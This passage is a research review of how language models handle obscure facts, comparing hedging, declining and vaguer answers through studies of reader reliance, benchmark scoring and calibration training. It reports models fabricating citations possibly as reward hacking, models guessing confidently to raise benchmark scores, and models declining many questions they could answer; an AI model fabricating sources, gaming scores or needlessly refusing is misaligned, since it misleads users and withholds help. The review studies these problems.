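The paper mainly analyzes the choice between answering and declining, and mentions hedging only as one of several other ways to signal uncertainty. OpenAI's summary for a general audience, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations.

Kang and colleagues had already shown that the score for abstaining can change how often a model guesses. They trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded or penalised for each reply. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In one version, abstaining also lost 3 points, and the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. In the other, abstaining scored 0, and the model abstained more as questions became less familiar.

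Both responses make sense. A blind guess among four options has an expected score of:

0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75

That is better than −3 but worse than 0. If abstaining scores 0, answering is the better choice only when the chance of being right is above 60%.

It is less clear that incentives like these explain the behaviour of released models. Sadi and colleagues note that the unmarked guesses in their study fit the account of Kalai and colleagues, but say that their experiment cannot show why the models guessed. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried a more direct test, giving 900 questions in law, science and medicine to open models at several stages of training. A third of the questions concerned well-known publications, a third real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct citation.

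The obscure publications were there to test whether models invent citations only because they can't recall real ones, or also because training rewards answers that look well supported. A model probably can't recall an obscure paper any more than one that doesn't exist, so if poor recall is the only cause, models should treat questions about both alike. If training also plays a part, Naboulsi expected it to increase invention most where the incentive was strongest.

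Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%, but the rise was not especially large on the questions where it was expected to be largest. With twelve models, the test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more models raised that chance to 83%, but the test still did not detect the effect.

Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the models with later training. Those models may have been rewarded for looking well sourced, or they may have learned to follow instructions and supplied citations because the user wanted them. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", and he points out that a firmer answer would require changing the reward during training. Kang and colleagues did that for "I don't know" in one small model, but neither study varied the reward for a hedge.

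## How do people read an answer without a hedge?

People rely on a plain answer almost as much as on one that expresses certainty. In an experiment on world capitals, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on plain answers 86% of the time, answers that expressed certainty 89% and hedged answers about 10%. Hedges had a weaker effect in a study that showed people whole answers, but people still agreed with the AI less often when it hedged.

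### How sure a single sentence sounds

For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues asked people to rate how confident sentences sound. They took 200 questions from SimpleQA and had four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, write answers at five levels of confidence, the lowest being a refusal. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then rated 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100, with five ratings for each. Their instructions were to judge only word choice and tone, not whether the claim was true.

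Many of the sentences are about subjects that few people know, such as small towns in Colombia. The paper gives these examples (the averages are calculated from the five ratings):

| Sentence | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm positive that the founding year of Pajarito, Boyacá, is 1853." | 85–95 | 90 |
| "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina." | 70–85 | 78 |
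| "The general consensus is that Cómbita's founding year is 1586." | 60–80 | 70 |
| "I would say Zerxus is 6 feet in height." | 55–70 | 62 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021." | 45–65 | 55 |
| "I cannot confirm the specific day, month, and year for that performance." | 25–45 | 35 |

The plain claim about Luce and Graham scored 12 points below the boosted one and 16 above the one with "I would say". Each score comes from one sentence and five raters, so the exact gaps mean little. The instructions also gave raters sample scores, including 60 for an "I believe" sentence and 0 for a refusal. Even so, all five gave at least 25 to the last sentence, which is close to a refusal.

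If readers take a plain claim to mean about 78% confidence, scores for faithful calibration need adjusting. The plain answer about Jerome Messam would have a decisiveness of 0.78 instead of 1, which would raise its faithfulness score from 0.40 to 0.62. A model that never hedges would get a cMFG of about 0.67 instead of 0.50, because plain wording would count as a light hedge.

However, the dataset is least reliable for plain claims. Tao and colleagues calculated an average rating for each level of confidence from the raters who had followed the instruction about refusals, and kept only ratings close to that average. This left 12,762 of 50,000 ratings. They then dropped every sentence with fewer than three remaining ratings. Each level should have started with about 2,000 sentences, but 988 remained at the moderate level and only 64 at the high level.

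Most plain claims are at the high-confidence level. In one example, a model had to write ten high-confidence sentences stating how old the musician Ken Noda was when he was invited to play at the White House. Eight were plain, and the other two only added "exactly" or "precisely". The low survival rate suggests that people disagree about how sure such sentences sound, though the accepted range may also have been too narrow at that level.

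Readers disagree about hedges too. Tao and colleagues point out that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". People's average interpretations of such phrases are fairly consistent across a population, though. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models interpret other speakers' hedges as people do. Seven of the ten models gave probabilities similar to people's.

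But the statement's truth affected the models' numbers much more than people's. This matters for studies that use a model to score decisiveness, because the model may give a lower score to a plain claim that it can identify as false. The problem is probably smaller for rare entities, since the model is less likely to have learned the right answer.

### Judging whole answers

Chatbots often explain their answers, which gives readers more to go on than a hedge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States a series of questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. The participants estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini.

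The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which readers did not see. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". They picked questions to cover a wide range of confidence, which made the set harder. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from.

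In the first experiment the models explained their answers in their default style. One reply began "The answer is [A] Velocity" and went on to give a reason. These are the results:

| | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: readers | AUROC: model | AUROC: readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

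Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities distinguished them fairly well. Readers were also far too confident in the answers to the exam questions. Their confidence was much better calibrated on the trivia questions, but they were no better at spotting errors there.

The second experiment varied the wording of the model's confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). For all three models, readers' confidence fell with each weaker wording.

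Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies with no explanation, which were typically nine words long. This matters for rare entities because models can write at length about them. In Braslavski and colleagues' study, GPT-5 gave almost as many facts about obscure rivers as about famous ones, so an answer about an obscure river would be about as long and reassuring, but less accurate.

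Some of the effect of wording may come from the content of the explanations. When told to explain its uncertainty, GPT-3.5 sometimes gave reasons against its own answer. In a physics example, its short explanation ended by naming a different option as correct, which would make readers doubt the answer. The nine-word replies don't have this problem because they contain only the answer and the level of confidence.

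Steyvers and colleagues then estimated how well readers would do if the wording followed the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings of replies whose wording matched that confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" for confidence of at most 0.65, "somewhat sure" for confidence between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" for anything higher. They used different cut-offs for the other two models. Readers' AUROC rose to 0.69 for GPT-3.5, 0.65 for PaLM 2 and 0.69 for GPT-4o mini.

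These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. But GPT-3.5's AUROC averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried. Another experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound either more or less confident, gave similar results.

But knowing which answers to doubt did not help people find the right ones. After rating each multiple-choice answer, participants chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve their choices. A reader who doubts a footballer's date of birth can't work out the real one, so the hedge is useful mainly if it leads them to check.

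### Relying on an answer or looking it up

Zhou and colleagues gave people that choice. They recruited 25 people in the United States and asked each of them 106 questions about capitals, taken from the hardest on the trivia website Sporcle so that participants would have to judge by the wording. An AI agent named Marvin began a reply with a phrase such as "I think it's", but participants did not see which city it named. They then chose either to rely on Marvin or to look the answer up later. These are some of the results:

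| Start of the reply | Relied on Marvin |
|---|---|
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| Plain answers (average) | 86% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

Each of the 25 participants accounts for 4 percentage points. "Likely" and "probable" mean nearly the same thing, yet their results differ by 44 points, so the order of the phrases in the middle of the table is not very reliable. The difference between plain and clearly hedged answers is far too large to be due to chance.

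In later rounds, the researchers gave participants a point for relying on a right answer, took one away for relying on a wrong answer, and gave nothing for looking it up. Relying on Marvin therefore raises a participant's expected score only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, as with a penalty of 1 in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. GPT-3 answered 19% of the least popular PopQA questions correctly, so a participant who relied on all of those answers would lose 0.62 points per question on average. When GPT-4 answered questions about rare entities in *Head-to-Tail*, it was right 54% of the time, so a participant who relied on those answers would gain an average of just 0.08 points per answer.

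The experiment probably exaggerates how much people respond to wording. Participants saw dozens of hedges and boosters in a row, with no answer or explanation to distract them, and looking something up took no effort.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, used a more realistic task. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people would be unable to answer from memory. Participants could use any source they liked, and most of them also saw a reply from an AI search engine, adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot. The AI was right on four of the eight questions. Two groups saw hedges on half of the replies, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The results were:

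| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Final answer was correct | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Said they used their own web search | 19% | 27% | 23% | 93% |

People agreed with the AI significantly less and answered significantly more accurately when it used first-person hedges than when it didn't hedge. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly on either measure, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges work better.

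The impersonal hedges lowered agreement with the hedged answers more than the first-person hedges did. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 85% of the unhedged answers and 71% of the hedged ones. Those who saw first-person hedges agreed with 80% and 73%, a gap that could be due to chance. People in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system again, so "I'm not sure" may have made them warier of all its answers.

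The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. Participants in the hedged groups were about as accurate on hedged questions as on unhedged ones. The overall gain probably came from participants being more cautious, and in an exploratory analysis it was attributable to their accepting fewer wrong answers. Hedges that appeared mostly on wrong answers would presumably help more.

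People who got unhedged answers from an AI that was right half the time were less accurate than people who had no AI. Few of them ran their own search once the AI had answered. One participant said, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

Hedges had much less effect here than in the capitals experiment. People without the AI reached the same answer as the AI 58% of the time, so unhedged replies raised agreement by about 22 points in the group that saw no hedges. Hedged replies raised it by about 15 points in the first-person group and 12 in the impersonal one. By this rough comparison, a hedge removed between a third and a half of the AI's influence, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' experiment it cut reliance by almost nine-tenths. Readers of a real chatbot are probably closer to Kim and colleagues' participants, because they see the full answer and checking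 it takes effort.

### What readers learn from earlier answers

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people adjust to an AI over 50 questions, telling them after each one whether Marvin had been right. When Marvin always boosted its right answers and hedged its wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. Two other groups, also of 25 people, saw five badly worded answers among the first 20 questions:

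| Marvin's mistakes | Right choices in the early, faulty rounds | Right choices in the later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Hedged five right answers | 66% | 98% |

People recovered from the unnecessary hedges but not fully from the confident errors, even though Marvin's wording was perfect in the later rounds. Some participants who had seen confident errors also began to rely on hedged answers, all of which were wrong.

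This learning depended on feedback that people seldom get about rare entities. A wrong date of birth for a minor footballer may never cause a visible problem, so the reader has no reason to trust the next unhedged answer less.

People can also read the same hedge differently depending on how the AI usually talks. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I*, had 50 people answer the same 30 geography questions with two agents. One mixed moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure" with boosters, and the other mixed the same phrases with hedges. People relied on the moderate phrases about 5 points more often when the hesitant agent used them. For "I'm pretty sure", the difference was 20 points.

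The team left out plain answers because people rarely override them. But most chatbots answer plainly almost all the time, so an occasional "I think" from one of them could be a stronger warning than the same words from an agent that hedges constantly.

Hedging made the agent less popular. Participants rated the hesitant agent's competence at 2.45 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for the confident one. They were also less willing to work with the hesitant agent again (40%, compared with 74% for the confident one). Participants in Kim and colleagues' study also became less willing to use a system that hedged in the first person. A developer that wants people to return therefore has a commercial reason to avoid hedges, even where they would prevent mistakes.

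### Readers in other languages

The experiments described so far were in English, with participants in the United States. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the question to other languages by studying bilingual people. Reliance was high in every language but differed significantly between them. Models also use epistemic markers differently across languages, so wording that suits English readers may not suit others.

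### Does the subject's familiarity matter?

Readers probably depend more on an answer's wording when they know little about the subject. Somebody who follows Canadian football might notice that a date of birth makes a player too old, but most people have only the reply to go on. None of the experiments above compared the effect of a hedge on familiar and unfamiliar subjects. The capitals and medical studies deliberately used questions that participants could not answer, so their results are relevant to rare entities but can't show whether wording matters less when readers know more.

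The closest test is by Steyvers and colleagues, who asked participants how well they would do on similar questions in each subject, then compared those who expected to get more than half right with the rest. For GPT-3.5's answers, readers who considered themselves knowledgeable had an AUROC of 0.60 and the others 0.58, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups' calibration was almost identical.

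This comparison shows how well people judged the answers, not how much they relied on the wording. Self-rated knowledge is also a weak measure. Participants usually did worse than the model when they overruled it, so few seem to have had much expertise.

In *Rel-A.I*, a separate experiment varied the field of the question, and this did affect how people responded to the same phrases:

| Share of replies people relied on | Mathematics | World religion | Law |
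|---|---|---|---|
| Boosters | 90% | 84% | 83% |
| Moderate phrases | 59% | 51% | 50% |
| Hedges | 15% | 7% | 7% |

The researchers suggest that people expect computers to be good at calculation. Familiarity is unlikely to explain these differences, because most participants probably found both the college mathematics and the questions about Jain terminology unfamiliar. Readers seem to have expectations about what an AI knows. If they also expect it to know less about obscure people, they may already trust unhedged answers about those people less, which would partly offset their greater dependence on wording.

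Researchers could test this directly by asking people about capitals that range from well known to obscure and adding a hedge to a random half of the AI's replies. They would also need a comparison group without AI help, as in Kim and colleagues' study. Nearly everyone knows the capital of France and would agree with a correct reply however it was worded, so only the comparison group could show whether people trusted the AI or already knew the answer.

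## Should a model hedge, decline to answer or give a less specific answer?

The choice depends mainly on how likely the model's best guess is to be right and how much a mistake would harm the reader. A hedged guess is usually the most useful reply when it has a fair chance of being right and the reader can check it. When the guess is very probably wrong, declining is better. For dates, numbers and places, a less specific answer can be better than either, because one short statement can cover a few nearby possibilities.

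### One birth year, three replies

Suppose a user asks which year Jerome Messam was born, and the model's developer puts the same question to it 100 times. It answers 1984 in 40 replies, 1985 in 25, 1986 in 15, 1983 in 10 and various other years in the remaining 10 (the numbers are invented). The reference text gives 1985. Instead of stating 1984 plainly, the model could reply in one of these ways:

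| Reply | What the reader gains | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but I think he was born in 1984." | A year to check, with a warning | The year is wrong, and a reader who ignores the warning may repeat it |
| "I don't know when he was born." | Protection from a false date | Everything the model did know, including the likely decade |
| "He was born between 1983 and 1986." | A true statement | The exact year, and any sign of which year is likeliest |

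The range works well here because the model's best guess was off by one year. If Messam had been born in 1984, the hedged reply would have given the right year, which the range would not have specified. The reader's purpose also matters, since a range is enough to work out whether he was in his twenties in 2010 but not to fill in a form that asks for his birth year.

### The case against declining

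Yona, Geva and Matias argue that models should hedge uncertain answers instead of withholding them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Models separate their right answers from their wrong ones only moderately well.
2. A model that avoids errors by declining must therefore withhold many right answers.
3. A wrong answer with a suitable hedge is a guess for the reader to consider, and does less harm than a confident error.
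4. A model should therefore give its uncertain answers, with hedges that match its own uncertainty.

The evidence for moderate separation is AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. One study they cite averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. Another found only 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o mini on biographies, which they consider close to the case of rare facts. They add that truth probes work poorly on new kinds of question, and that models trained to confess deliberate rule-breaking did not learn to confess factual errors.

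Some researchers believe that models represent the truth internally and that better probes will find it. Yona, Geva and Matias think the search is worthwhile but doubt that one signal covers every obscure fact. The probe that Cheang and colleagues trained did better on rare entities than their range suggests, but training the model to refuse such questions also made it refuse many it had answered correctly.

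To estimate how many right answers a model loses by declining, Yona, Geva and Matias simulated one that gets 25% of questions wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. If it declines the questions it is least confident about until errors fall to 5%, it loses 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only at 0.95 or more.

The 5% appears to be a share of all questions, including the declined ones. A simple model in which confidence follows two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, reproduces the 52% on that reading. For 100 questions, the result is:

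| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident answers | 36 | 5 |
| Answers the model would decline | 39 | 20 |

Even after this loss, 5 of the 41 answers the model gives (12%) are wrong. Lowering that rate to 5% would mean losing around nine in ten of the right answers.

If the model hedges the 59 uncertain answers instead of declining, the reader keeps all 75 right answers. The hedge is also informative, since 34% of hedged answers are wrong compared with 12% of plain ones. But hedging relies on the same imperfect signal as declining, so two-thirds of the hedged answers are right and the reader can't tell which.

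The simulated model is right three times out of four, which is generous for rare entities. Suppose instead that it gets only 20 answers in 100 right, about as many as GPT-3 did on the least popular PopQA questions. With the same AUROC and the same limit of 5 errors, the bell-curve model gives:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident answers | 5 | 5 |
| Answers the model would decline | 15 | 75 |

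Declining now loses about three-quarters of the right answers, so it looks even worse by the measure that Yona, Geva and Matias use. But it withholds 75 wrong answers and only 15 right ones, whereas hedging would give the reader all 90 as guesses. Their argument for hedging is therefore strong for moderately obscure subjects, where a model is often right, and much weaker for subjects it hardly knows.

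### How tests of obscure facts treat a hedge

Two widely used tests consist of questions about obscure facts, which the model must answer without searching the web. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut OpenAI's SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000, removing errors and near-duplicates such as most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. One of the remaining questions is about the date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics. These are more about specialist facts, such as which county contained a farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case, than about rare people.

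In both tests, a second language model grades the replies. Its instructions imply these grades for the question about Messam:

| Reply | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|
| "1984" | Wrong | Wrong |
| "I'm not sure, but I think 1984" | Wrong | Unclear |
| "I don't know, but it could be 1984 or 1985" | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| "Between 1983 and 1986" | Not attempted | Probably partly right |
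| "I don't know" | Not attempted | Not attempted |

On SimpleQA Verified, a model that hedged all its wrong answers and none of its right ones would score the same as a model that gave the same answers without hedging. The "Hedged" column in the published results counts replies that the grader marked as not attempted. AA-Omniscience leaves little room for hedges, because its prompt instructs the model to give "JUST the answer" or to say that it doesn't know.

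The tests differ on whether a guess is worthwhile. The main AA-Omniscience score is:

score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

Partly right answers and refusals add nothing, so a guess pays only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. SimpleQA Verified uses an F1 score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones and simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × right ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

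On SimpleQA Verified, a guess raises a model's expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the 2025 results with an F1 of 55.6%, so it would gain from any guess with better than a 28% chance of being right. If it had a 40% chance of guessing Messam's birth year correctly, guessing would raise its expected score on SimpleQA Verified but lower it on AA-Omniscience.

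These are some of the results that Haas and colleagues reported, with the wrong answers calculated from their figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Right, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 42.8% |

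Yona, Geva and Matias cite these results as evidence of the trade-off. Models either answered nearly everything and made many mistakes, or declined often and gave few right answers. Claude Opus 4 declined almost two-thirds of the questions, yet the answers it gave were no more reliable than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But the models also differ in factual knowledge, so the table can't show how many of the declined questions Claude Opus 4 could have answered correctly. Measuring that would require testing one model at several levels of caution.

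### Where newer models stand

The trade-off seems to have eased in recent models. When AA-Omniscience appeared in 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision, dropped questions that most models could answer. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on this version with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

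The site also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not fully right. For Gemini 4 Carbon it is 11%. Together with the score, that determines the share of right answers:

right − 0.11 × (1 − right) = 0.54, so right ≈ 0.59

For Claude Fable 5.1 the site gives the accuracy directly. The approximate results are:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
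|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Gemini 4 Carbon reaches the simulation's target of 5% errors while answering 59% of questions correctly. It can't have withheld 52% of its right answers to do so, because its right answers would then have covered more than 100% of the questions. Nobody has published how many it withheld, but no model on the test got more than 68% right. If Gemini 4 Carbon would have got 75% right by always answering, it withheld about 22% of its right answers, and its AUROC under the bell-curve model is near 0.88. This rough estimate, based on specialist questions, suggests that the AUROC range of 0.70 to 0.85, which comes from older models, understates what the best current ones can do.

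In late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro on the original questions. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest rate, 4%, but its overall score is outside the top three, so it got fewer than half of the questions right. A low hallucination rate alone is easy to achieve. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined to answer nearly everything.

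Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also declines often on obscure material. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card (its report on the model's testing), reports that the model answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly. On a harder test in 12 languages, based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, it was wrong 12.1% of the time and replied "Unsure" 55.2% of the time, so it was right on at most a third of the questions. The summary calls this well calibrated, but the figures don't show how often the model replied "Unsure" when it could have answered correctly, which we would need to know to judge that claim.

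All these results show how well models choose between answering and declining. None of them shows whether the answers carry suitable hedges.

### Objections to hedging

Yona, Geva and Matias want a model's hedges to match its uncertainty on each question, because hedging everything wouldn't help readers tell which answers are doubtful. They respond to the complaint that users prefer decisive answers by noting that a hedge can be small, such as a flag on a single date. They also warn that a model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question names a rare entity. This would be better than hedging everything, since models are more often wrong about rare entities, but it would put the same warning on every answer about an obscure footballer, however reliable the model is on that player.

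Hedging might also excuse guessing. Yona, Geva and Matias define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer no longer counts as one if the model adds "I think". A developer could then report fewer hallucinations without making any more answers correct. Yona, Geva and Matias do address a related worry, that work on hedging would take effort away from making models more knowledgeable. They argue that the two are complementary and that companies already have strong reasons to improve knowledge, but this doesn't stop a developer from hiding errors behind hedges. Counting hedged errors as errors, as SimpleQA Verified does, is a better safeguard, provided that a separate measure rewards appropriate hedging.

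Readers may ignore the hedge. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, people still agreed with most of the hedged answers. Similarly, a program that needs a birth year for a database may be unable to use "possibly 1984". A refusal can't be mistaken for an answer, which favours declining where an error could do serious harm, for example on the dose of a little-known drug.

A model would not hedge on errors that it repeats consistently. Yona, Geva and Matias call these "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can fix them. Declining to answer when the model's answers are inconsistent would not catch them either, so these errors limit what hedging can achieve but are not a reason to prefer refusal.

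The most practical objection is that a chatbot could look up the answer. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools such as web search. Yona, Geva and Matias reply that a model still needs a measure of its own uncertainty to decide when to search and whether to rely on a source that contradicts it. They cite studies in which search agents used their tools far more than necessary. This is a good reason to give models an internal signal of uncertainty, but a weaker reason to express that uncertainty to users, who have little use for a hedged guess if they can get the correct answer within seconds.

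Search won't settle every question, though. Each question in the original SimpleQA came with at least two web pages that supported its answer, but many obscure people have no such page, or have several that disagree. A model that finds nothing must still choose whether to hedge, decline to answer or give a less specific answer.

### Widening the answer until it is safe

Telling a model to be less specific when unsure does little by itself. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) tried one such prompt, and faithfulness scores barely changed. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) develops a more systematic method, which treats an answer as a set of possibilities. "1984" allows one year, "between 1983 and 1986" allows four, and "I don't know" allows every year. Declining is therefore the least specific answer, and a model can be vague while still ruling out most possibilities.

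The method works in five steps:

1. The model answers the question 100 times.
2. A second language model groups answers that mean the same thing and counts each group.
3. Starting from the most common answer, the second model adds the groups closest to it in meaning, which produces a series of wider and wider sets. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often.
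4. For each set, the second model writes a statement that is true of every answer inside the set and false of those outside.
5. On questions with known answers, the researchers find how many of the 100 samples a set must cover for its statements to be true often enough.

For Messam, the set would grow from 1984 (40 of the 100 replies) to 1984–1985 (65) and eventually 1983–1986 (90). Covering 90 replies doesn't make a statement 90% likely to be true, because a model's repeated answers can all be wrong. The last step corrects for this. If statements that cover 90 replies turn out to be true only 60% of the time, a developer who wants 80% of statements to be true must choose less specific ones.

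Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to answer the questions and GPT-4o to write the statements. One question was where Pepi Litman was born. The most specific answer, Kyiv, was wrong, and so was a less specific one, a major cultural and historical centre in central or eastern Ukraine. Only the least specific answer, a major cultural and historical centre of Ukraine, was true, and it gives the reader the country but not the city they asked for.

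On both SimpleQA and Natural Questions, the share of true statements rose steadily as the sets widened, and it stayed within the guaranteed limits. With wide enough sets, Llama 3 8B was right more often on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, a much stronger model that answers 38% of the questions correctly. The comparison favors Llama, because the grader accepted any relevant statement consistent with the true answer, however vague, while GPT-4o had to name the exact fact.

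The method also beat declining to answer by a wide margin on SimpleQA. Even the answers that Llama gave most consistently were often wrong there, so restricting it to those answers helped little. But the comparison matched declining 40% of questions, for example, with making statements that covered 40% of the sampled answers. Those percentages measure different things, so it is hard to tell which approach left readers with less information.

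The researchers measured how much information is lost when answers become vaguer. They estimated how surprising each statement would be to someone who had seen only the question, since an obvious statement tells a reader little. The estimated surprise fell steadily as the sets widened. When they simply asked Llama to rewrite its answers to be safer, it tended to go straight to statements with little content.

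The guarantee holds on average over questions like those used to set the threshold. If a developer sets the threshold on a mixture of famous and obscure people, the resulting statements could be nearly always true of the famous people and much less often true of the obscure ones. To get the same guarantee for rare entities, the developer would need to set the threshold on questions about rare entities. The sampling and rewriting also take a lot of compute, although Jiang and colleagues showed that a small model can learn to do the rewriting directly.

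Less specific answers suit some questions better than others. A model can widen a year to a range of years or a town to a region, but the possible directors of a little-known film may have nothing useful in common. One of the researchers who checked a sample of the statements by hand had to leave out two about people because they relied on criteria such as whether a surname is "traditional".

A model can also combine a hedge with a range: "My best guess is 1984, but he was almost certainly born between 1983 and 1986." This gives the reader a year to check and a range to fall back on if that year is wrong. SimpleQA Verified would mark the reply wrong in that case, because it commits to 1984.

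## How can a model be trained to hedge when it is likely to be wrong?

Developers can try to teach a model when to hedge by testing it on questions whose answers they know, then training it to sound less sure on questions similar to those it got wrong. The main methods for short answers differ in how they estimate the chance of an error and how they put that estimate into words. None of the studies behind these methods broke down its results by the popularity of the subject, although one included a test of obscure facts.

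### Predicting errors and rewriting the answer

The term "linguistic calibration" comes from the work of Mielke and colleagues on BlenderBot. After measuring the chatbot's overconfidence, they built a system to correct it:

1. People labelled BlenderBot's answers to questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions. They marked each answer as right or wrong, and as confident, hesitant or an admission of not knowing.
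2. The researchers trained a small language model on 2,000 of these labels to recognise confident wording, which let them label many more answers automatically.
3. They trained another program, the calibrator, on 50,000 questions. It takes BlenderBot's internal activity and estimates the chance that the answer is right.
4. They fine-tuned BlenderBot to rewrite its own answer in a confident or hesitant tone while keeping the content the same.
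5. When the calibrator's estimate was above 37.5%, the system produced a confident rewrite. Otherwise it produced a hesitant one.

To show their system working well, Mielke and colleagues chose a test question about what type of animal a garron is. It is a small, sturdy horse, but BlenderBot answered without hedging that it was a lizard native to the Americas. The calibrator evidently gave this answer a low chance of being right, because the final reply was "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard". The rewrite hedged the wrong answer, as intended, but also added the unhedged claim that Garron is a town in France.

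These are the results for 3,793 test questions. The third row is calculated from the published figures and combines hesitant answers with admissions of not knowing, which the labellers found hard to tell apart:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of confident answers | 1,062 | 72 |
| Right, among confident answers | 13.7% | 38.9% |
| Right, among all other replies | about 1.4% | about 4.4% |
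| Right overall | 4.8% | 5.1% |

Confident answers became almost three times as likely to be right, and overall accuracy did not fall. But the system achieved this by answering confidently much less often. The share of BlenderBot's right answers that sounded confident fell from about 80% to about 15%. If we consider only whether a reply sounded confident, these figures imply that the AUROC dropped from about 0.77 to 0.57. The earlier figure is inflated because many of the original hesitant replies contained no real answer and so counted as wrong. The drop also reflects the researchers' choice of cut-off, which they picked to make confident answers as accurate as possible, however many right answers ended up hedged.

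The hesitant tone may also have lowered accuracy. When the researchers forced a confident rewrite on every question, 7.7% of answers were right, compared with 5.1% for the full system. Hesitant rewrites probably left out some answers the model could have given.

The study did not test rare entities separately, but the calibrator seems to have mostly learned which questions are easy. A version that used only BlenderBot's processing of the question, and not its answer, did almost as well. The calibrator also rated just 28 test answers as more likely right than wrong, and most of these were about famous subjects such as Las Vegas and *Game of Thrones*. A calibrator like this would probably hedge most answers about obscure footballers, which is the shortcut that Yona, Geva and Matias warn about.

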